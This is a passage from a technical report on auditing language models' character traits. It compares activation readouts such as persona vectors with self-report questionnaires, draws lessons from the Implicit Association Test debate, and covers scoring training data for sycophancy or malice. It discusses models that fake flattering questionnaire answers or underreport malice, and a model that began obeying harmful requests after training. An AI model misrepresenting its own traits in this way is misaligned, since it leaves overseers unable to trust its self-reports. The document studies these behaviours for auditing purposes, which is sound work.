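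These tests only show that models can fake their answers when told to. To test whether an assistant also does this without being told, an auditor could use the paired format, matching "I enjoy hurting people" with an equally unflattering statement about another trait. If the assistant scores as more malicious on such pairs than on ordinary ratings, it probably chose its ratings to look good.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) uses another design to distinguish a motive that a model represents but does not report from one it does not represent. The model rates a possible motive for a person's action in a story, and a readout for that motive is taken from the same token as the rating. A low rating with a high readout suggests suppression, while two low scores suggest that the model does not represent the motive. An auditor could adapt this design to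 self-descriptions, but the effect of asking the question would make the results harder to interpret.

### Whose malice is it?

The readouts in the story study detect the motives of people the model reads about. They came from stories about 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. A malice direction built from persona prompts might also respond to characters in a text, since OpenAI's toxic persona feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters.

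An auditor could test whether the readout distinguishes the assistant's own malice from someone else's by having the assistant summarize, in neutral language, conversations in which the malicious person is the user, a fictional character or someone in the news. If the readings rise about as much as when the assistant itself acts maliciously, the readout doesn't distinguish the two. Taking readings only over the assistant's reply helps, but the model still has to represent a malicious person to write about one.

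There is some evidence that activations can distinguish self-description from other text. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) found that the words models used when examining themselves corresponded to their activations, but the same words in other contexts did not.

### What to test next

The table gives a next step for each combination of malice scores. A low self-report is a benign one.

| Readout | Self-report | Possible explanations | Next test |
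|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model has become malicious, or it is playing a part | Rate its behavior in new situations, without a role or a questionnaire in the conversation |
| High | Low | The self-description is wrong, or the readout reflects style, topic or another character | Rate its behavior in new situations, including neutral ones |
| Low | High | The direction misses this kind of malice, or the model agrees with items too readily | Rebuild the direction from replies that raters found malicious, if there are any |
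| Low | Low | The model is benign, or both measures miss its malice | Steer a copy toward malice and see whether either score rises |

When the readout for malice is high but the self-report is benign, harmful behavior would support the readout. The auditor could then look for why the self-report failed, first by changing the questionnaire's format and then by steering the model. If the model's answers show malice when it has to choose between paired statements, it was probably answering to look good. If steering changes its behavior but no format changes its self-description, it is more likely that the model gives a fixed answer or lacks access to what the readout measures.

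If raters find the behavior harmless, the auditor should rebuild the direction from different topics and styles. A low reading on the new direction would suggest the first one measured something else. If the reading is still high, that is a reason to keep testing, because a readout can rise before any misaligned replies appear, as OpenAI's toxic persona feature did.

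## What did psychology learn from comparing implicit and explicit measures?

Psychologists have found a similar disagreement between measures in people. Many people say they have no racial preference, but on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) they pair pleasant words with White names faster than with Black names. Psychologists call a test like this an implicit measure and a self-report an explicit one. They have argued for more than two decades about what implicit measures add, and an auditor who is inclined to trust a readout over a model's self-description can learn from that debate.

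### How the test works

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, designed the test to detect attitudes that people would rather not report, or could not report because they were unaware of them. It relies on people being faster when two categories that they already associate share a response key. The race version has five steps:

1. The person sorts first names, pressing a left key for names more common among Black Americans, such as Latonya, and a right key for names more common among White Americans, such as Heather.
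2. The person sorts words, pressing left for pleasant ones ("lucky") and right for unpleasant ones ("poison").
3. Names and words alternate. The left key now means Black or pleasant, and the right key means White or unpleasant.
4. The person sorts names again, with the keys swapped.
5. Names and words alternate again, but now the left key means White or pleasant and the right key means Black or unpleasant.

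The score is the difference in average response time between steps 3 and 5. Someone who averages 900 milliseconds in step 3 and 750 in step 5 scores 150 milliseconds, which shows a preference for White names. The order of the two pairings can affect the score, so half of the participants do them in reverse order. When Greenwald and colleagues tested attitudes that nearly everyone shares, such as liking flowers more than insects, the difference averaged 223 milliseconds when the easier pairing came first and 129 when it came second.

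Twenty-six White students took the race version of the Implicit Association Test. They were 179 milliseconds faster on average when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. On one questionnaire, 19 students reported no preference or a preference for Black people, but 18 of those 19 had test scores favoring White people. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that familiarity could also explain the scores, since the students probably knew the Black names less well and people tend to like what is familiar. A malice direction that responds to theatrical language has the same kind of problem, because a high readout could reflect the style of the text instead of malice.

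The test also gave the result that researchers had good reason to expect in an experiment with Korean American and Japanese American students. Each group showed a preference for its own surnames, and the preference was stronger among students more immersed in their culture. A readout could be tested in a similar way on models that developers have trained to differ in the trait.

The flower experiment also allows the comparison that Campbell and Fiske recommended, because it measured two attitudes in each student, both implicitly and explicitly: preference for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons. The implicit scores for the two attitudes correlated at .58, and the explicit scores at .41. Implicit and explicit scores for the same attitude correlated at only .19. The method mattered more than the attitude, though the .19 may be low partly because almost everyone prefers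 flowers to insects.

### Agreement and prediction

Implicit and explicit measures typically showed low agreement. Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test*, combined 126 studies and found an average correlation of .24. They list five possible reasons: people may shade their self-reports, lack access to the association, or retrieve different information from memory when asked; differences between the two methods may affect responses; or the two measures may concern unrelated things. Agreement was higher when people gave their self-reports more spontaneously and when the two measures covered more similar content, so at least some of the disagreement depended on how researchers asked.

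Three meta-analyses compared how well implicit and explicit measures predict behavior. The earliest, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), covered topics from consumer choices to race. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered behavior toward social groups in general.

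| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Implicit measure | Explicit measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | All topics | .27 | .36 |
| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | Racial discrimination | .24 | .12 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Racial discrimination | .15 | .10 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Ethnic discrimination | .12 | .15 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | Behavior toward social groups | .14 | .11 |

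The figures from Kurdi and colleagues are what each measure adds to the other after a correction for unreliability. The rest are ordinary correlations.

In the 2009 analysis, the IAT predicted racial discrimination about twice as well as self-reports did, as one would expect if people hide their prejudice. Most of that advantage disappeared when Oswald and colleagues added results that the earlier analysis had left out or miscoded, and separated out the brain-scan studies. IAT scores correlated at .42 with brain activity, much more strongly than with any behavior, but Oswald and colleagues did not think a difference in brain activity should count as discrimination. A readout could also correlate with other measures of a model's internals and still predict its behavior badly.

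Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) replied that small effects can add up to substantial discrimination. Oswald's team answered in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that IAT scores explain at most a small part of discrimination, however researchers analyze the data. Both points can be true, but the first doesn't much help an auditor who is judging one model, because a correlation of .15 accounts for about 2% of the variation between individuals.

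Results differed widely between studies. In Kurdi and colleagues' data, the average correlation was .37 in 13 studies with the most favorable designs, in which the test closely matched the behavior, and .02 in six studies with the least favorable designs. Half of all the studies had 40 participants or fewer, too few to detect most of the correlations in the table.

A correlation also cannot show that implicit associations cause the behavior. Experiments that try to change the associations are a better test. A 2019 meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues found that such experiments could change implicit scores, usually slightly, without a corresponding change in behavior.

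### One attitude or two?

Some psychologists took the low agreement as evidence that people have two attitudes, one they can report and one they cannot. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) argues that people have only one, which the IAT measures with more error than a questionnaire does.

His case draws on a study in which more than 3,000 medical students rated their racial attitudes and took the race IAT three times over six years. Self-ratings from different years correlated at .43 to .52, and IAT scores at .37 to .40. The two measures correlated with each other at about .20 when students took them at the same time and at .17 to .19 when they took them years apart, so whatever the measures have in common is stable.

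But random error can't explain all of the disagreement. If we treat the average correlations over time as reliabilities, the highest correlation we should expect between the two measures is $\sqrt{.47 \times .39}$, or about .43, and the actual figure is less than half of that. Something stable must affect one measure and not the other. Schimmack attributes it to the method, but a defender of the test could attribute it to the hidden attitude.

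A second implicit measure, evaluative priming, can help decide between them. It measures how seeing one thing, such as a face, changes how quickly people classify the next word as good or bad. If both tests detect a hidden attitude, they should correlate better with each other than with self-reports. In data collected by Vianello and Bar-Anan, the IAT correlated with priming at .24 for race and .38 for politics, but with self-ratings at .31 and .63. This supports Schimmack, but the race data are less clear, because priming also correlated better with the IAT (.24) than with self-ratings (.15). The two tests share something that the self-ratings lack, though it may only be their reliance on speed.

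Vianello and Bar-Anan replied with their own statistical model of the same data. In their model, implicit political attitudes predicted past voting well (.66) and explicit ones hardly did (.10), whereas the figures in Schimmack's model were .11 and .71. Vianello and Bar-Anan's implicit and explicit factors correlated at .9, and with predictors this similar, a small change in assumptions can change which one appears to predict voting. According to Schimmack, another reply, by Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham, argued that attitudes arise from the person and the situation together, so the test need not measure an enduring trait. The medical students' results are evidence against this explanation for the low agreement.

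*Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites research in which people accurately predicted their own IAT scores, which is hard to explain if they have no access to the attitudes the test measures. But *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports that IAT scores predicted White Americans' support for a Black woman suing over discrimination against her natural hairstyle, even after controlling for explicit attitudes. The test may therefore add some information to explicit measures, but the case for a separate hidden attitude is weak.

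### When each measure should predict behavior

The psychologist Russell Fazio proposed that implicit and explicit measures can disagree even if a person has only one attitude. Seeing something automatically activates a person's attitude toward it. The person can then override that reaction, but only if they have both the motivation and the opportunity (enough time and attention). A questionnaire gives people plenty of opportunity, and a fast sorting task gives them very little. Implicit measures should therefore predict spontaneous behavior, such as how close someone sits to a stranger, while explicit measures should predict considered decisions. The two should agree when people don't want to override their automatic reaction.

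The evidence supports the claim that explicit measures predict behavior better when people can control it. Kurdi and colleagues found that the expected correlation between explicit measures and behavior rose from .01 for behavior that people can hardly control to .16 for behavior that they can control easily. But implicit measures predicted both kinds about equally well. Oswald and colleagues also found that the IAT predicted discrimination poorly whether the behavior was spontaneous or deliberate.

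### What carries over to activation readouts

A disagreement between a readout and a self-report is not in itself evidence that the model is hiding something. Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of .14 between implicit and explicit measures of racial attitudes, and argued that this did not damage the case for their test, because theory did not require the two to agree. That is reasonable, but it also means that the low correlation was not evidence for the test. To avoid treating disagreement as support for the readout, an auditor can decide in advance which behavior by the model would count against it.

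An indirect measure can be harder to fake without being more accurate, because it can have other sources of error, such as the unfamiliar names in the race IAT. Different indirect measures also give different results. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* tested four of them on 250 outcomes, and no two led to the same conclusion in more than 75% of the analyses. Likewise, a finding about one method of computing a trait direction may not hold for another.

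Unreliability accounts for some of the IAT's low correlations, but it is often a poor explanation for a readout's low correlations. If a readout has a reliability of .95 and a questionnaire has a reliability of .90, they could correlate at up to about .92. A correlation of .20 would mean that they mostly measure different things, and the auditor would still need to find out which, if either, measures the trait.

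### Word-association tests for language models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the IAT for language models. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and told it to write one of the names after each word. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(J,w)}{N(J,w)+N(J,o)} + \frac{N(B,o)}{N(B,w)+N(B,o)} - 1$$

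where $N(J,w)$ is the number of wedding words paired with Julia, and $J$, $B$, $w$ and $o$ stand for Julia, Ben, wedding and office. If the list has seven words of each kind and the model follows the stereotype for five of each, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 1 means that it followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means no bias.

GPT-4 had looked unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question about social groups left out the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. But when Bai and colleagues gave it eight positive and eight negative words to pair with "white" or "black", it paired every positive word with "white" and every negative one with "black". Across eight models, they found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method on seven models, most of them newer, and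 also found bias in word associations but none in answers to direct questions.

A model that pairs Julia with weddings may know the stereotype without acting on it, so Bai and colleagues also asked models to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on management. GPT-4's odds of making the stereotyped choice were 2.7 times higher for each one-point increase in its association score. However, the two tasks were in the same prompt and had similar content. The word-pairing task could have influenced GPT-4's decisions, just as answering a sycophancy questionnaire changed how models behaved later in the same conversation.

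The test is indirect, but it still scores what the model writes. To compare it with an internal measure, Bai and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They couldn't see GPT-4's embeddings, so they used ones from separate OpenAI models. Bias in these embeddings correlated with GPT-4's word-association bias at .36 for individual prompts and at .72 after averaging by stereotype. The word associations predicted decisions better than the embeddings did, both for GPT-4 and for an open Llama model whose internals they could examine. An internal measure can therefore predict behavior less well than an indirect test of outputs, although embedding bias is not the same as a persona vector.

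Letting a model reason before it answers may be the closest equivalent to Fazio's opportunity, since models don't face the time pressure that the IAT puts on people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the word-association test with reasoning turned on and found less bias in some cases. An auditor could check whether a malice readout predicts a model's immediate replies better than those it writes after reasoning.

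### Where the analogy fails

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) infers an association from how fast people press keys, so like a questionnaire, it is a test of behavior. An auditor who uses a readout of a model's activations still has to infer that a direction in them represents malice, but can examine the steps between the activations and the reply, which psychologists cannot do with response times.

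Auditors can also steer a model by changing its activations, so they can test cause and effect far more directly than psychologists can. Psychologists can only try to shift an association through persuasion or practice. If behavior stays the same, they may not know whether the association was unimportant or the procedure changed only how people take the test. However, an activation direction that steers a model well may still be a poor readout.

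Tests are also easier to repeat on a language model than on a person. People who retake the IAT remember the first time, and even the order of the steps can change their scores. A model keeps no memory of earlier runs, so an auditor can run the same weights on the same conversation as often as needed, changing one sentence or one activation direction at a time. This lets the auditor measure how much of a disagreement between the two measures comes from the wording of the question, which psychologists have had to estimate by comparing studies of different people.

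## Can trait scores be compared between models?

If the developer's assistant has a sycophancy reading of 3 and a competitor's open model has one of 5, the competitor's model isn't necessarily more sycophantic. The readings may be on different scales, just as 30 °F isn't warmer than 5 °C. Two versions of one model are easier to compare because one version's weights were derived from the other's.

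### Why a 3 and a 5 cannot be ranked

The two models' activations may not even contain the same number of values. Nghiem and colleagues worked with four open models of 7–9 billion weights, whose activations had either 3,584 or 4,096 values, depending on the model. A direction with 3,584 values has no dot product with an activation that has 4,096.

Persona vector readings can't be compared directly between models even if their activation vectors have the same length, because the thousandth number in one model has no connection with the thousandth in another. If you rotated all of a model's activations and undid the rotation wherever a later layer reads them, the model would write exactly the same text, but persona vectors found before the rotation would give meaningless readings.

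Scale is just as arbitrary. If you multiplied the activations by ten and had later layers divide by ten, every reading would be ten times as large, but the model would behave the same. The length of the average activation varied about 80-fold across the four models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the numbers in Gemma 3 12B's activations vary several hundred times as much as those in Llama 3.1 8B's, even among texts of the same kind.

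Nghiem and colleagues also took readings from different layers in different models, using layer 14 in Llama and Mistral, 16 in Qwen and 21 in Gemma. Each model's direction comes from its own activations under the persona prompts, so a model that exaggerates more when playing a flatterer gets a different direction.

### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire avoids these problems, since every model answers from 1 to 5. But models can share a scale without their answers sharing a meaning. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the answer to item $i$ as

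$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the trait, $\alpha_i$ the item's starting point, $\lambda_i$ how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ noise. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose two models answer 4 to "I tell people what they want to hear". The first has an intercept $\alpha$ of 1 and a loading $\lambda$ of 1, so its trait level is 3. The second has an $\alpha$ of 3 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, so its trait level is 2. If the models had equal $\lambda$s (metric invariance) but different $\alpha$s, a one-point change in score would reflect the same change in the trait for both, but the auditor still couldn't tell which model had more of it. Comparing their trait levels also requires equal $\alpha$s (scalar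 invariance).

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume invariance even between language models. Their example is MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with 303 on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent in general. Similarly, training an assistant to say that it doesn't want to please anyone could lower its self-reported sycophancy without changing how it treats users.

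In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire while playing different personas. When people answer, the items fall into five groups, one for each trait, and forward and reversed items move in opposite directions. None of the models reproduced the five groups. GPT-4 showed some separation between forward and reversed items, but the other two did not, so the items seem to have worked differently from one model to another.

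Meyer and colleagues measured models' tendency to answer high or low, which has the same effect as giving each model its own $\alpha$. It raised some models' answers and lowered others', so two models could swap ranks when the mix of forward and reversed items changed. Meyer and colleagues warn that a tester could manufacture a profile by choosing the items. Balancing forward and reversed items removes this tendency from the score but doesn't correct for unequal $\lambda$s.

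Some researchers think strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that cross-cultural researchers still dispute the requirement, and that a well-known index of human values fails to meet it across countries. A questionnaire that fails the requirement could still be useful if its scores predicted behavior, but the scores from Contreras's questionnaire hardly did.

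### Putting readouts on a common scale

The same equation can describe a readout, with a different $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ for each model. To rank models, an auditor has to correct for both.

Nghiem and colleagues divided changes in their readings by the length of the original model's average activation. This removes the 80-fold difference in size, but it assumes that a trait takes up the same share of the activation in every model. A model might have long activations for reasons unrelated to character. Even after this correction, a monitor calibrated on the four models failed on a fifth until the researchers recalibrated it.

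Weak evidence suggests that the assumption can fail even between versions of one model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set their steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length. To make the open model Apertus 8B impolite, they used a fraction of 0.15 before its assistant training and 0.7 afterwards. They chose these values partly to keep the text coherent, so they aren't direct measurements of scale, but evidently no single fraction was best for both versions.

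An auditor could instead give every model the same prompts and express each reading as a number of standard deviations from that model's average. Suppose one model's sycophancy readings average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading of 55 in the first model becomes 1.5, and a reading of 3 in the second becomes 2. The second reply is more unusual for its model, but it may not be more sycophantic, because the first model might flatter everyone. Standardizing sets every model's average to zero, which removes the difference the auditor wanted to measure. The method can therefore find unusual replies within a model, but it can't rank models by their average sycophancy.

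Judged replies can supply the missing starting point, as they do in persona-vector neutrality interpolation, provided the judge applies the same standard to every model. An auditor could avoid having models act out a trait by asking people to rate ordinary replies from each model, then fitting a separate line for each model that predicts the ratings from its activation readings. The ratings would provide the common scale, and the readouts would only estimate ratings for replies that nobody had rated.

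A simpler option is to have one model read both assistants' replies and project its own activations onto its own sycophancy vector. All the readings then share the same space, scale and direction. But this makes the reading model a kind of judge, which can detect flattery in the replies but not anything inside the assistants that the replies don't show.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

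Researchers can also learn a map between two models' activations. They run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix $M$ and a constant $b$ that predict model A's activation from model B's, so that $h_A \approx M h_B + b$. A direction $w_A$ for reading a trait in A then becomes a direction for B:

$$w_A \cdot h_A \approx w_A \cdot (M h_B + b) = (M^{\top} w_A)\cdot h_B + w_A \cdot b$$

The direction carried over to B is $M^{\top} w_A$. A steering vector needs a map fitted the other way, from A to B, because it is added to B's activations.

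Sadeghi and Becker transferred readouts and steering vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment among a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using maps between the models' activations fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. Transferred readouts kept 81–91% of the above-chance accuracy of the target model's own readout and ranked roughly nine in ten pairs of texts correctly. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. The readout transferred better than the steering vector in 11 of 12 comparisons, which is encouraging for auditors. But some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variation in activations on neutral text and only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

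Other tests of steering have had mixed results. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors carried from one model to another made the second model answer in some languages but not others, and they worked less well for instructions about format. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a stricter map, essentially a rotation, which assumes that both models arrange concepts with the same distances and angles between them.

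Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared directions across models without fitting a map between them. They ran five models on the same 300 prompts, called anchors, and subtracted each model's average anchor activation from its activation for each anchor. They then described each direction by its cosine similarities to these centered activations, which gave a list of 300 numbers that could be compared between models. They did this for ten properties, including sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. For the same property, the lists from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.19 with those from Gemma. Kim and Han had picked each model's layer to maximize this agreement, so 0.79 is probably an overestimate.

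Classifiers trained on the other models' anchor coordinates separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic benchmark prompts almost perfectly in the four similar models, but in Gemma they ranked 79% of pairs correctly. So a direction that transfers well to several model families may transfer poorly to another, and an auditor needs labeled examples from the new model to find out.

Neither study shows that a score of 3 means the same thing in two models. Both tested whether a carried direction could sort texts within the target model, using texts the models read rather than wrote. A fitted map can also hide the difference the auditor is looking for, because the constant $b$ makes the two models' average scores equal on the texts used for fitting. If training had pushed one model's activations toward sycophancy on every text, the map would remove that shift as if it were only a difference in coordinates.

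### Comparing patterns of traits

Some comparisons between models don't require a common scale. Multiplying a model's readings by 10, or adding 5 to all of them, leaves the correlations between its traits unchanged. An auditor can therefore check whether sycophancy and honesty are negatively correlated in both models.

Nghiem and colleagues found such a shared pattern in all four models. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) had positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. Geng and colleagues also found that a model's trait directions are related to one another in much the same way as people's impressions of characters. But these comparisons ignore scale and starting point, so they can't show which model is more sycophantic.

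Models with similar patterns can also differ in ways that matter to an audit. Nghiem and colleagues ranked the seven traits by how much each helped to detect dangerous fine-tuning, and found that the rankings from different models were almost unrelated, with a median correlation of 0.04. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that the effects of personas on one model only moderately predict their effects on another, even when the scale is adjusted for each pair of models. It concludes that researchers still have to measure the target model itself.

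### Versions of one model

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's existing weights only a little, so an auditor can read the model before and after along the same direction at the same layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how long a direction lasts by extracting persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, when the model was learning to predict text and was not yet an assistant. Vectors for "evil", sycophancy and impoliteness worked after about 0.22% of pretraining, while humor took much longer to develop. At five of the points, they compared the vectors with random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels, and the persona vectors had three to ten times the effect on the model at that stage.

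These early vectors still steered the finished assistant, even after it was trained on example replies, on preferences between replies, and by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But in Apertus, "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, although those for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked.

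These tests examined steering, not readouts. The earliest OLMo vectors also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. If activations varied equally in every direction, readings along an early and a final vector would correlate at about 0.3, so one would account for about 9% of the variance in the other.

A direction can also be biased toward the character it was derived from. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained readouts of a model's preferences while it played one persona, then tested them on six others. The readouts transferred to all six, and to characters built in by fine-tuning, but their predictions were skewed toward the original persona's preferences. A sycophancy direction from the developer's old assistant might therefore understate how much the new assistant has changed.

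Rebuilding the direction for each version creates a different problem, because the score can change even when the activation doesn't. In the earlier three-number example, the activation (2, 1, 5) scored 2.0 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the developer rebuilds the direction after fine-tuning and gets (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), which has a cosine of 0.87 with the old one. The same activation now scores about 4.2, so sycophancy seems to have doubled. Directions can differ this much without any retraining. When Nghiem and colleagues had a model paraphrase their persona prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the originals.

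The developer should therefore keep the old direction for measuring change, and build a new one as a check when there is reason to doubt the old one. One reason is long retraining, especially if it turns a base model into an assistant or teaches an assistant to reason at length. Another is that the old direction no longer distinguishes the new version's replies that people rate as flattering from those they rate as candid. The developer can then measure both versions along both directions. If sycophancy rises along both, the result doesn't depend on which direction is used. If it rises along only one, the developer needs ratings to decide which direction to trust.

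### Which comparisons are sound now

It is safest to compare scores within one model, as long as the direction, layer, token position and prompts stay the same. The developer can also rank its 60 fine-tuned versions along a single direction if it first checks on some of them that the ranking matches people's ratings.

Neither readouts nor questionnaires can yet rank models from different families. An auditor can say that sycophancy rose in two unrelated models, but not that it rose more in one than in the other, because that comparison requires the models to have equal $\lambda$s. To find out which of two unrelated assistants flatters users more, the auditor should send both the same messages and have people rate the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them.

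## Can a readout flag training data that would change a model's character?

A model can process text it didn't write, so a developer can take readouts over training examples before training on them. If examples that would make the model more sycophantic stand out in the readouts, the developer can remove them, or keep them and steer the model during training. Chen and colleagues proposed both persona vectors and a score for finding such examples, called the projection difference.

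### Scoring an example before training

A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and a reply that the model will learn to imitate. The developer scores it with the model as it is before fine-tuning:

1. Run the model over the prompt and the example's reply, average the activations over the reply, and project the average onto the trait direction.
2. Have the model write its own reply to the same prompt, and project that reply in the same way.
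3. Subtract the projection of the model's own reply from the projection of the example's reply.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the score as

$$d = v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

where $v$ is the trait direction, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the example's reply, $y'$ the model's own reply, and $a$ the activation.

Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the three-number example represents sycophancy. In one training example, a user asks for feedback on a business plan. The example's reply has activations (3, 4, 1) and projects at 5.0, while the model's own reply has activations (1, 2, 1) and projects at 2.2, so the difference is 2.8. In a second example, a user asks for a gushing wedding toast. The example's toast projects at 6.2, but the model's own toast is almost as gushing and projects at 5.6, so the difference is 0.6. The example's toast has a higher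 projection than the business plan reply, but training on it would probably change the model less.

The developer can rank examples by this difference, or average it over a dataset to compare one dataset with another.

A questionnaire can't flag such data before training, because it measures the model that answers it, and that model's score is the same whichever dataset the developer is considering. The developer could train a copy on each dataset and give every copy the questionnaire, but this would reveal a change only after training, and finding the responsible examples would take many more copies. The developer could also ask the model how sycophantic each example looks, but then the model would be judging the data rather than describing itself.

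### A shortcut for data attribution

The surest way to learn what an example does is to train the model with it and without it, which is far too expensive to repeat for every example. Data attribution methods estimate the result instead. One family of these methods, influence functions, estimates how a behavior $\phi$ would change if an example $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

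Here $\ell(z)$ is the model's error on the example $z$, and each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how much a quantity changes as each weight changes. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training error. An example has a large positive influence if the weight changes that reduce the model's error on it also strengthen the behavior.

Kowal and colleagues let $\phi$ be the projection onto a trait direction, and call the result concept influence. They then simplify it by dropping $H$, ignoring how a weight change made for one input affects another, and replacing the remaining gradient with the gap between the activations of the example's reply and the model's own reply. This leaves the projection difference. The derivation explains why the score might work, but any of the three simplifications could be badly wrong in practice, so the real evidence comes from retraining.

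The simplifications save time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time to invert $H$, and 142 seconds with the projection difference. Generating the model's own replies took most of the 142 seconds. The vector filter, which skips that step and uses the raw projection, took 57 seconds, but it would rank the wedding toast above the business plan.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares whole datasets, from every stage of training, by their raw projections onto a sycophancy direction. It treats a high projection as only suggestive evidence that a dataset strengthens sycophancy. That caution is right, because a raw projection can't distinguish data that would change the model from data that resembles what it already writes.

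### Removing the flagged examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on two models and four datasets, each an even mix of good and bad examples. The bad examples contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in math problems. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained the model and had a judge model rate how evil it had become.

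Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. Concept influence did best overall. The projection difference and the vector filter beat ordinary influence functions when the bad data resembled the trait, as with opinions and medical advice, but they did much worse on the math mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This is a serious weakness because developers would most want help with data that, like a wrong sum, isn't obviously dangerous.

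They also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised a Qwen model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, and all of these evil scores are very low.

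Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference training, in which each example pairs an accepted reply with a rejected one. After such training, the open model OLMo 2 7B began to obey harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers built a direction from the change in the model's replies to 150 of these requests. They scored 378,000 training examples by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected replies matched that direction.

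Removing the 30,000 top-ranked examples cut the harmful behavior by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by a judge model or a gradient-based attribution method. Swapping their accepted and rejected labels instead cut it by 78%, because many of these examples rewarded complying over refusing. Scoring cost about $30, compared with $320 for attribution and $500 for the judge, but both of those methods did better when Goodfire removed the fewest examples. The direction also came from a model that had already been through the training, so Goodfire was explaining a known change. To predict a change, a developer needs a direction it can build before training, such as a persona vector.

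### Judge models and influence functions

The most obvious alternative to a readout is a judge model that reads the data, because it works before training and needs no white-box access. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared several filtering methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They removed the 6,000 examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model on the rest.

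| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation change during training | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Projection onto a trained direction | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The closest of these to the projection difference is the projection onto a trained direction, which doesn't subtract the model's own reply. It did well, but the judge was nearly perfect, probably because risky financial advice is easy to recognize by reading.

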